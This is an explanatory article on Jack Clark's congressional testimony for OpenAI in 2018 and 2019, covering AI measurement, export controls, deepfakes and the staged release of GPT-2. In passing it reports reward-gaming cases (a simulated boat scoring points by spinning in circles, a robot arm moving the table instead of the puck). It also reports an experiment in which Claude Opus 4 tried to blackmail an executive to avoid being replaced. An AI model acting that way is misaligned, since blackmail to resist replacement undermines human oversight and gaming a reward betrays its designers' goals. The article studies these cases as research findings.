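# Jack Clark's testimony to Congress for OpenAI, 2018 and 2019

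## The three hearings and OpenAI's witness

Jack Clark testified about artificial intelligence (AI) to three panels of the US House of Representatives in 2018 and 2019, while he worked for OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT. The first hearing dealt with AI policy in general, the second with faked video and other media, and the third with the social and ethical effects of AI. In February 2019, between the first two hearings, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that writes text, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Four months later, Clark explained that decision in writing to the House Intelligence Committee.

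House committees hold hearings to gather information before writing laws and to monitor the government and industry. The committee picks the subject and invites the witnesses, who usually appear as a panel.

| Date | Committee | Title of the hearing | Chair | Clark's post at OpenAI | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2018 | Oversight and Government Reform, Subcommittee on Information Technology | Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part III, Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy | Will Hurd | Strategy and Communications Director | Gary Shapiro (Consumer Technology Association), Terah Lyons (Partnership on AI), Ben Buchanan (Harvard) |
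| 13 June 2019 | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes" | Adam Schiff | Policy Director | David Doermann (University at Buffalo), Danielle Citron (University of Maryland), Clint Watts (Foreign Policy Research Institute) |
| 26 June 2019 | Science, Space, and Technology | Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications | Eddie Bernice Johnson | Policy Director | Meredith Whittaker (AI Now Institute), Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League), Georgia Tourassi (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) |

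Hurd was a Republican. Schiff and Johnson became chairs after the Democrats won the House in November 2018.

The April 2018 hearing was the last of three that Hurd's subcommittee held on AI. Six members attended, according to the official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). Sixteen attended the Intelligence Committee's hearing, according to the list in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Hurd and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, sat on both panels and so heard Clark twice. Schiff wanted social media companies to adopt policies on faked media before the 2020 election. A doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had recently drawn millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours.

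In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, told the witnesses that the committee would spend the next few months on a bipartisan bill to support a national AI strategy.

Clark was the only witness on the three panels whose laboratory was trying to build general-purpose AI. Shapiro spoke for a trade association of 2,200 companies and Tourassi for a government laboratory that applies AI to medicine. Most of the others studied the technology or its effects from outside. Whittaker was openly critical of the industry and told the Science Committee that much of what people know about AI comes from company marketing departments.

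OpenAI's other witness in this period was Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer. He testified to two Science subcommittees on 26 June 2018, exactly a year before Clark addressed the full committee, so the two appearances are easy to confuse. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brockman said that AI researchers habitually publish nearly all their core work, and that a discussion was only starting about which results were "too powerful and should be kept private", which each company was deciding for itself at the time.

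### Clark's work before and after

Clark was a journalist who wrote for The Register and Bloomberg before he joined OpenAI in 2016 (Lake, 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*). He told the Intelligence Committee that he had spent about eight years as an investigative technology reporter, and offered this as a reason to listen to him on how newsrooms check their sources (Clark, 2019, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). The printed witness list for April 2018 gives his title only as "Director", but he introduced himself as strategy and communications director. By the time of the two hearings in June 2019, he was policy director.

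He also helped to produce the AI Index part-time, a Stanford project that collects figures on the progress and use of AI. Clark (2018) said in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, his statement for the Oversight subcommittee, that this work had shaped his views on what government should do. At all three hearings he urged government to measure AI more closely. He knew the subject first-hand, and he was also recommending more of the kind of work he did himself. Closer measurement was also Brockman's main recommendation in June 2018.

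Clark left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. He testified to the House Science Committee again in February 2024, as Anthropic's head of policy (Clark 2024, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). In June 2025 he testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*), whose senior Democrat, Krishnamoorthi, had heard him speak at hearings in 2018 and 2019. He has been Anthropic's head of public benefit since March 2026, and he leads the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to publish what it learns about the effects of its own technology.

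### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Clark wrote with Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and others, came out in February 2018, two months before his first hearing. It examined how criminals and hostile states could do harm with AI that already existed or was nearly ready. Clark repeated some of its examples to the subcommittee. Attackers could use ready-made AI to improve their existing hacking methods, forge more convincing material for a long, targeted intrusion, or convert a cleaning robot to deliver a bomb.

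These cases share a difficulty that policy people call dual use. The technology that finds a tumour in an x-ray can also be used to pick out a person for surveillance. Clark doubted that traditional controls, such as those on weapons, would work, because the technology is software that runs on ordinary computers and people all over the world develop it. He looked instead to the habits of researchers, who he thought should "think twice" before they released something that others could easily misuse.

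The report made OpenAI a natural witness, because it was an AI developer that had put its name to a public account of how AI could do damage, and lawmakers were reading that account. Robin Kelly, the senior Democrat on Hurd's subcommittee, quoted the report's warning about cyber attacks in her opening remarks, before Clark spoke. Two months later, at Brockman's hearing, Bill Foster of Illinois said he had stayed up "way too late" reading it the night before.

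### What OpenAI was at each date

In April 2018 Clark described OpenAI to the subcommittee as a non-profit research company, and Brockman also called it a non-profit that June. Clark did not use the word "non-profit" when he introduced OpenAI in 2019. He called it an "artificial intelligence research company" before the Intelligence Committee and a "research and development company" in his 26 June statement to the Science Committee (Clark, 2019, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

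The new wording was accurate, because in March 2019 OpenAI had created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and pay them a limited return, while the non-profit's board kept control. Clark did not mention this arrangement in either introduction.

The motive was largely the cost of computing, which a charity would have trouble paying. By OpenAI's own analysis, the compute, or amount of calculation, used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years. Brockman told the Science subcommittees that a single project, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines. He doubted that universities could get access to anything similar.

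Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, less than four weeks after Clark's last appearance, at the Science hearing. In June 2020, OpenAI released its first paid product, a service that let other companies build its language models into their own software.

OpenAI had nothing on sale during any of the three hearings, which counts in Clark's favour as a witness. He could discuss the failures of Google's photo software and IBM's medical system without sales of his own to protect, and he described OpenAI's failures alongside theirs. In one, a simulated boat that should have been racing learned to collect points by spinning in a lagoon while on fire.

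But Clark was not a disinterested witness, especially in 2019. By then OpenAI had an entity that could take investors' money. Talks with Microsoft were probably under way in June, since an investment of that size takes time to negotiate, although nothing in the testimony indicates whether Clark knew of them. He was open about one interest, writing to the Intelligence Committee that OpenAI's mission required "a stable national and international policymaking environment" for advanced AI. The rules matter a good deal to a laboratory that expects to build such systems, even if it has no customers yet. The April 2018 statement raises the least concern about self-interest of the three, but even there he spoke for an organisation that stood to gain from more public money for AI research and from norms in place of hard regulation.

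### Deepfakes, synthetic media and language models

Clark used "synthetic media" as the broad term for video, images, audio or text that people generate or alter with software, increasingly with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media, usually video, that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did.

The examples Schiff used on 13 June 2019 illustrate the difference between deepfakes and other synthetic media. In one clip, a journalist fooled his mother with an AI copy of his own voice, the audio equivalent of a deepfake. Another clip was a deepfake that put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the body of the comedian Kate McKinnon. Schiff then showed four portraits and asked which of the people were real. None were, so the portraits are synthetic media but not deepfakes in the strict sense, which requires a real person. The Pelosi video did misrepresent a real person, but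 it was made with crude manual editing and no AI. Schiff relayed the nickname "cheapfake" for such videos.

In 2014, according to Brockman's written statement, the best computer-generated faces were low-resolution pictures. By 2017 people had trouble telling generated faces from photographs, and free software let anyone make a deepfake. When Clark first raised the subject in April 2018, he still had to explain that "deepfake" was the name of a technique for putting celebrities' faces onto actors in pornographic films. He then asked what would happen when someone did the same to a politician. Fourteen months later the Intelligence Committee held a whole hearing on that question.

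Text is on the list of synthetic media because language models, such as GPT-2, can generate it. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of writing to predict the next word in a sentence. To generate text, a user types an opening, and the model repeatedly predicts a likely next word and adds it to the end until the text is as long as the user wants. The opening also affects the style, so a first line that reads like a newspaper makes a news-like article more likely.

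### What the records can show

Clark's testimony survives in several forms, and they differ in what they are good evidence for.

The written statement is the prepared text that a witness files with the committee. It has room for definitions, footnotes and detailed proposals, and it is the best guide to what Clark and OpenAI were willing to endorse publicly. It is poor evidence of what lawmakers took in. Hurd, the chair, thanked the April 2018 panel for its written statements and called them helpful, but that doesn't show how many other members had read them.

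The witness gives the oral statement at the start of the hearing and has five minutes for it. The members present could at least hear it, and it shows which points Clark kept when he had to cut. His written statement of 13 June 2019 has a section on GPT-2 and OpenAI's reasons for releasing it in stages. In his oral statement that day, he did not name GPT-2 and said only that OpenAI had been considering "different ways to release or talk about" its technology. The episode therefore seems minor in the oral statement, though central in the written one.

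Clark's answers to members during a hearing are the least scripted part of the record. The questions depended on which members attended and what interested them. Each member of the Science Committee had five minutes for the whole panel, so Clark's silence on a topic may only mean that nobody asked about it. Members can also send questions after a hearing, and the Science Committee printed Clark's replies to these as an appendix. He had time to check facts and consult colleagues for those replies, so they are more like a written statement than an exchange in the room.

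Transcripts also contain errors. In the Intelligence Committee's transcript, Citron twice speaks of what "law canon" should do about deepfakes, where she almost certainly said "law can and". Clark's own written text is safer to quote when his exact wording matters.

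## What the written statements argued

### Measurement

Clark based his case for measuring AI on gaps he had found while working on the AI Index, and he listed several in his April 2018 statement. Companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. Robotics researchers had no standard environments for comparing their robots. There was little information on where governments and companies were using AI, and little coordinated testing of whether it was ready for fields such as healthcare.

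Clark wanted the government to hold more competitions like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran in 2016. He also wanted it to fund long-term measurement and perhaps put one agency in charge, suggesting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A more unusual idea was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He wrote that however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the government would get the most accurate view of AI by learning about it for itself.

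His best evidence for this was a set of job forecasts that disagreed widely. The World Economic Forum thought AI might destroy around 7 million jobs by 2020 and create 2 million. Gartner, a research firm, expected 1.8 million losses and 2.3 million new jobs. McKinsey's range for 2030 was 400 to 800 million jobs lost and 555 to 890 million created. Nobody could tell from these forecasts whether the net effect would be good or bad, let alone where to pay for retraining.

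Competitions look like a less reliable tool, because choosing what to measure is evidently hard even for a specialist. In the transcript of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing, Hurd asked Clark how the government would pick the winner of a contest on Medicare overpayments. Clark replied that an AI system achieves whatever goal its designers set, so they need to pick the right one. He then suggested grading the teams on how quickly a person gets through the system. That is a poor goal for Hurd's example, because a program that approved every claim immediately would win while making overpayments worse. Clark did say that he was thinking on the spot and that the government should study a goal before setting it.

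Clark's proposal was more concrete by 26 June 2019, when he asked for the equivalent of a "publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI. The government would continuously test AI products for harmful failures, and NIST could develop a "bias test suite", a collection of datasets for testing whether a system works equally well for different people and objects. Federal agencies would also disclose more about the AI they buy. Clark had spent over two years gathering data on this for the AI Index and found that the usual way to learn that a company or agency used an AI system was a vendor's press release, a news report or a leak.

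One weakness of the weather comparison is that a weather service can put a thermometer almost anywhere, while much of the information about AI belongs to companies. Clark put the secret self-driving figures first on his list of gaps, but nothing he proposed in the three statements would have required the companies to disclose them.

Clark was still cautious about mandatory rules when he testified for Anthropic in June 2025. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory outside checks. According to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), Clark replied that it was too early and that government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He did want a federal law, possibly based on transparency. When Khanna asked what to do about jobs, Clark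 recommended collecting more data, which was a rather thin answer seven years after his first hearing. Khanna asked, "Data is fine, but anything else?" and Clark repeated that they had to start with data.

In 2019 Clark wanted test suites that the government would share with industry, but in his 2025 statement he argued that tests relevant to national security should stay private so that developers cannot game them. His example was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On some public tests, R1 appeared to be approaching the best American systems, while Anthropic's private tests put it about six months behind. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which is a good reason to have a government agency run such tests.

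### Norms instead of controls

The *Malicious Use* report had left Clark doubtful about weapons-style controls on AI. In his April 2018 statement, he instead proposed norms, meaning a shared sense among developers of what is acceptable. Norms that worked could later become "templates for law".

He offered two pieces of evidence that norms work. Researchers had exposed biases in AI systems, and the operators had usually made substantive changes without any new law. AI Now, Whittaker's institute, had worked with communities that public-sector algorithms were likely to affect, and had drawn up recommendations for government bodies. Both cases involve organisations that critics can identify and embarrass. The threat of embarrassment doesn't deter hostile intelligence services or people who make fake pornography anonymously. Norms could still slow them down if researchers stopped publishing tools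 that are very easy to misuse, but nearly all capable researchers would have to cooperate.

At the hearing, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said the United States had strict export controls on satellites and nuclear technology but none on AI, and asked Clark whether the Commerce Department needed that authority. Clark called this a question of "existential importance" and answered that export and arms controls "do not really apply here". He said AI runs on consumer hardware and rests on mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country. He recommended norms, safety research and close tracking of what AI can do. Issa brought up North Korea's weapons and said he might have a different view on export controls.

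The US government has since moved much closer to Issa's position, though mostly by restricting hardware. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chip controls are consistent with what Clark said about mathematics and software, since a student in Beijing can still learn the algorithms and run a small model at home. But he was wrong to talk as if all AI ran on consumer hardware. Four weeks after the hearing, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Developers can only sustain that growth by buying ever more chips, and governments can require licenses to sell them.

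Clark had come to agree with this by 2025. "This all runs through compute," he told the select committee, and he asked Congress to strengthen the chip controls. In writing he also asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. Because weights are software, this request is much harder to reconcile with his answer to Issa. The most likely explanation is that a company can keep its best model's weights secret, but nobody can withdraw a published technique. Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

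The controls have not kept all advanced chips out of China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another witness in 2025, cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 of them there in 2024. He said Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips through cloud services, or download models that American companies had published and run them on chips they already owned. Clark had raised an objection close to this last point in 2018. Beall recommended the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would block the cloud rentals. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked whether the 2022 rules were fatally flawed because they limited computing power but allowed chips with very fast memory. Clark did not answer directly but said the Commerce Department needed more technical staff.

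The administration's policy has also been inconsistent. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, the former White House official Feith (2026) described how the administration blocked sales of one such chip, Nvidia's H20, in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July.

The government has also used export controls on AI models themselves, although Clark thought such controls unsuitable in 2018. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that in June 2026 the government imposed sweeping restrictions on the latest models from Anthropic, Clark's own company. A bipartisan group of House members called this "a significant new application of export control authorities". The government could restrict these models because a single American company held them, which is not true of most of the AI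 that Clark described to Issa.

### How AI systems fail

In his 2019 statement, Clark told the Science Committee that AI had become "good enough" to use widely, and that people should ask whom it was good enough for and at which tasks. In a well-known image-recognition contest, software gave each picture five labels and succeeded if one was correct. Its success rate rose from about 72% in 2010 to more than 97% in 2017. But accuracy can drop for people who differ from those in the training data, or for household products that are common in poorer countries.

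Clark divided AI failures into two classes by cause. In a process failure, the people who build a system do not prepare it for the conditions it will meet. Google Photos labelled a black man as a gorilla, which Clark thought probably happened because Google had collected too little data and done too little testing. IBM's Watson sometimes recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. Relying on a report by STAT News, Clark blamed badly chosen data and a bad procedure for collecting opinions on which treatments work.

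In a learning failure, the system pursues its goal in a way that satisfies the literal instruction but isn't what its designers wanted. OpenAI's simulated racing boat spun in its lagoon because OpenAI had rewarded it for scoring points, which usually went with winning. In another OpenAI simulation, a robot arm that was supposed to move a hockey puck to a different point on a table moved the table instead.

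Some failures have both technical and social causes. A video service may train its software to maximise viewing time, which can lead users towards extremist material, and the company may also fail to study the effect on them. Clark thought these mixed cases were among the hardest, because solving them takes social as well as technical analysis.

Clark judged that process failures did more harm in 2019 and that learning failures might matter more in the long run. This is plausible, but he gave no counts, and his classes overlap. People chose the boat's reward, so its behavior could also be called a process failure. His 2025 testimony included a case that fits the forecast better. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some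 runs Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said at the time that this behavior had appeared only in extreme experiments.

### The compute figures

Clark also argued in the Science Committee statement that failures could grow along with AI systems. Citing OpenAI, he said compute had risen 300,000-fold in "the past six years". Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, would have produced a 12-fold rise in the same period.

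The two figures do not fit a six-year period. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings (2¹⁸ is 262,144), which take a little over five years at three and a half months each. A 12-fold rise is about 3.6 doublings, which take roughly five and a half years at 18 months each. Six full years would allow four 18-month doublings, or a 16-fold rise.

The figure of 12 came from OpenAI's original wording, which gave the period only as "since 2012" and is preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Clark seems to have rounded the period up. OpenAI's corrected version uses a two-year doubling period for Moore's law, which gives a 7-fold rise. The gap is enormous on any of these figures, so the slip doesn't weaken his argument.

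OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the same analysis, covered selected, well-known results, and its estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three. It attributed the growth in training compute mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Clark was therefore comparing a rise in spending with an improvement in chips when he cited Moore's law. He warned that economic forces could change the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the growth slowed from about tenfold a year to 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

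Clark concluded that AI might progress faster than people's intuitions suggest, and this has held up well. Even 4.2-fold annual growth in compute comes to almost 100,000-fold over eight years. He also concluded that technical weaknesses would "scale up" with compute unless developers found smarter algorithms and better ways to govern themselves. He may have been right, but OpenAI's analysis is no evidence for this because it counted calculations and did not measure failures.

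### Synthetic media

In his statement of 13 June 2019, Clark told the Intelligence Committee that fake media would get worse and that few technical fixes work on their own. He said people would have to treat digital media as "by-default untrustworthy" unless a reliable source vouched for it.

His main reason was that faking is a very basic operation, in which software learns the patterns in one set of data and applies them to another, for example one person's voice to another person's words. The same techniques help to analyse health data and design bridges, so scientists will keep improving them. The techniques also need only a desktop computer with a good graphics card. Photo and audio editing had already gone from expensive and difficult to cheap and easy, and more bad actors had started using them at each stage.

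Detectors of AI-generated content may not keep up with generators, because some generators are trained to fool a detector, so a better detector can train a better generator. Clark did not know whether generators or detectors would win in the long run, and he asked for research on whether detectors could stay ahead.

In the meantime, he wanted platforms to combine detectors with other signals, such as whether the account that uploaded a video behaves like a bot. Someone posting a fake would then have to beat several systems at once. He also asked for steady research funding through agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

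Clark suggested that platforms use labels. A phone could certify that a video came from its camera and that nobody had altered it, and a clip without a known origin would carry a notice such as "information provenance unknown". Editing software could keep a log of changes. He also considered a label for suspected fakes but noted that it would show forgers which of their fakes had been detected. He wanted government to provide public education, common ways to measure fakes and detectors, and competitions to build better tools. He suspected that large-scale regulation would become necessary later.

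The evidence Clark had gathered for the hearing was slight. He and his colleagues looked online and found free programs for making deepfakes, including some that ran in a web browser, and paid services, which they did not explore in detail. This is decent evidence that the tools were easy to get, but not of how good the fakes were or how many people made them.

Clark also asked the AI community for comments and received 25 replies from people in industry, academia, journalism and other professions. He reported common themes without saying how many people held each view. One theme, which could be expected from AI researchers, was that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive.

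Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, was much less worried. In a statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence for the same hearing, he compared deepfakes with Photoshop. In 1990, *Newsweek* warned that digital editing would let governments deny photographic evidence of their crimes. Instead, Westling argued, the public learned from clumsy fakes and scandals, and newspapers adopted rules against altering pictures. He thought Congress should help people adapt faster through education and avoid broad legislation, which could suppress legitimate speech.

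Westling also doubted that realism matters much, because people believe what fits their views or comes from someone they trust. In one study, almost 30% of subjects came to "remember", at least partly, an event that researchers had only described to them. This is a good argument against treating deepfakes as a separate problem, but it also weakens his remedy, because teaching people how video editing works will not help much if they believe fakes for reasons other than realism.

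The Photoshop comparison works best for public figures, because journalists have a reason to expose fakes of them. It offers little to a private person whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. Clark's advice also has a drawback, since people who distrust all video will distrust genuine footage too. He mentioned Gabon, where suspicion of a government video had become linked to an attempted coup. The two men agreed more on policy than on the size of the threat, and both put education before regulation.

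Detection of fakes remains unreliable. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. A standard accuracy score was 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Methods for recording a file's origin have advanced further. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits that closely resembles Clark's log. But a missing record is weak evidence that a file is fake, because a screenshot loses the record and many genuine files never had one.

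In 2025, André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked Clark about deepfakes and information warfare. Without mentioning labels, Clark called for better monitoring of what people do on AI platforms and for companies to keep sharing incident reports voluntarily.

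## The GPT-2 release and what Clark told Congress about it

OpenAI knew one form of synthetic media, text, from its own work. In April 2018, ten months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Clark had raised the idea of holding back research. When he asked developers to think twice before releasing things that others could easily misuse, he suggested they do so by adopting an "adversary mindset" and looking at their own work as an attacker would.

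He attached the OpenAI Charter, a recently published statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promised to provide public goods, which then included most of its AI research. But it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. OpenAI did not explain in the Charter which results it would withhold or who would decide. Ten months later, it quoted the passage on publishing to justify withholding GPT-2.

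### How GPT-2 worked and why it worried OpenAI

Clark and six others wrote OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find good pages, OpenAI followed links on Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of GPT, an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and the data.

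OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to continue web text, but it gained some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions because the web contains many examples of people doing these things. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do poorly on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

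OpenAI was worried about GPT-2 because a user could easily steer it with the opening text. Clark told the Intelligence Committee that in tests before the release, the same model could produce a news article or something like a children's story. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate anyone who had written a lot online, or produce "troll-grade propaganda" for social networks.

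Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of text, gave more control over the output. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. This was the best evidence of possible misuse in the February announcement because OpenAI had built the review generator, whereas it could only "imagine" the other misuses it listed, which included spam and phishing.

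### The account Clark gave the Intelligence Committee

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. In his written statement that June, Clark described two strategies behind this decision. The first was staged release, which let OpenAI watch how people used each version and adjust its view of the threat. It had released the medium model in May and would publish its thinking about larger models in August. The second was partnerships, in which OpenAI privately shared the larger models on non-commercial terms with outside groups that would study misuse and defences against it.

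OpenAI kept to this timetable. It released the third model on 20 August with a follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019). It released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

| Version | Release date | Parameters | Size relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| Medium | May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
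| Large | 20 August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| Full | 5 November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

Older accounts list the two smallest models at 117 million and 345 million parameters. OpenAI originally published those figures and later corrected them.

Clark's dates were right, but his statement would have led a committee member to think that OpenAI had planned the staged release from the start. OpenAI had not announced any stages in February. It said that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" came with the May update, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

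Clark was also vague about why OpenAI released the medium model, attributing it to "continued evolution in the wider AI research field". OpenAI explained more directly in its May update that many others could already train a model about as capable, so there was less to gain by withholding it. In February, OpenAI had conceded that some researchers could reproduce even the full model, and it hoped only to limit their number at first and allow time for discussion. Clark left this out of his section on GPT-2, although he wrote elsewhere in the statement that AI capabilities are hard to contain. The omission mattered because the committee was worried about the 2020 election and needed to know how long withholding a model could help.

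Clark admitted that OpenAI did not know how to gather evidence about the threat systematically or weigh the threat against the model's value to science. OpenAI decided to be cautious anyway, partly to start a conversation about publication norms and partly to try some out. Clark asked for funding for research on how other fields with dangerous knowledge, such as gene editing and nuclear materials, deal with possible misuse.

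The decision was both a precaution and a demonstration for other laboratories. OpenAI could be wrong about the danger of GPT-2 and still think the demonstration was worthwhile, which makes the policy hard to refute. Members heard very little of this from Clark. He mentioned text in a list of what the new tools could do, saying they could "write text to sound like someone else online", according to The Register's *AI is not the cause, it’s an accelerant*.

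### What the tests found

By August OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuned models were harder to detect. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reported on the partnerships and OpenAI's own research.

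OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in Cornell's first study judged GPT-2's articles credible. The figure for real *New York Times* articles was 83%. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. That design is sensible, but it can't show what GPT-2 would achieve by posting thousands of articles without a human editor.

A second Cornell study, with 300 stories and 200 respondents per model, compared GPT-2's sizes. Readers gave the medium model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the large model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the large and full models made it more inclined to release the full model.

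The reasoning is fine for that one decision but flawed as a general method. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can reach, in small steps, a model it would have refused to release at the outset. The score rose by 0.84 from the medium model to the full one, more than four times the rise OpenAI cited.

The results on detection were discouraging. OpenAI trained a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because most text online is genuine. If GPT-2 wrote 100 out of 10,000 articles and the detector were wrong about 5% of each kind, it would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 genuine articles, so about 84% of the articles it flagged would be genuine.

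Forgers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model or changing its sampling method. OpenAI concluded that platforms should combine detectors with human judgment and data about who posted the text, much as Clark had advised Congress in June. It published the detector to help other researchers, knowing that this would also help people evade it.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and each version could produce propaganda for its ideology. This is good evidence that an extremist group could do the same. OpenAI found little evidence that any group wanted to, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, where the people discussing misuse mostly had a limited understanding of the technology.

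Public forums were a reasonable place to look for spammers and petty fraudsters, though an intelligence service was unlikely to discuss its plans there, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The absence of spammers and fraudsters suggests that they did not yet find GPT-2 worth the trouble. It doesn't show that staged release kept them away, since by November they had been free to use the large model for 11 weeks.

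### The critics and the copies

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described academic language researchers' reaction to the decision as largely negative. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. In Twitter posts collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, addressed Clark by name and accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote on Twitter that withholding the model inflated its importance and also stopped anyone from checking.

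The Next Web accused OpenAI of manipulating the press, intentionally or not, by sending journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI in general. OpenAI replied that it had never meant to say this model was known to be dangerous. It said it just wasn't completely sure the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators as a class. That matches the February announcement, in which OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right. The headlines were much less careful, and OpenAI benefited from them.

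The weakest of these complaints, in hindsight, was that GPT-2 was "nothing special". The model set records on seven of the eight language-modelling tests that OpenAI used, and OpenAI later arrived at ChatGPT largely by building bigger models of the same kind. The complaint about reproducibility was stronger, because scientists check a result by repeating it, and OpenAI had withheld the data and training code they would need.

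The decision also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with Photoshop were flawed because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The best test of the policy came in August 2019. In its follow-up post, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its work. Within nine days, a team at Brown University released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done much of the work, using about $50,000 of cloud computing from Google. The team adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt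 the training data from Reddit links. They could not tell whether their filtering matched OpenAI's, and several attempts to contact GPT-2's creators failed.

They said they published because so many people could copy GPT-2 that secrecy offered little protection, and because large language models were the best tools for spotting text written by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

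OpenAI had therefore gained about six months, or less if some of the groups it spoke to were willing to share what they had. After August there was hardly anything left to protect. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model, and it admitted that larger models had come out in the meantime. It kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

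Other laboratories followed OpenAI's example. Grover's developers at first withheld their largest versions, the software company Hugging Face declined to release a large conversational model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a medium-sized text generator. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

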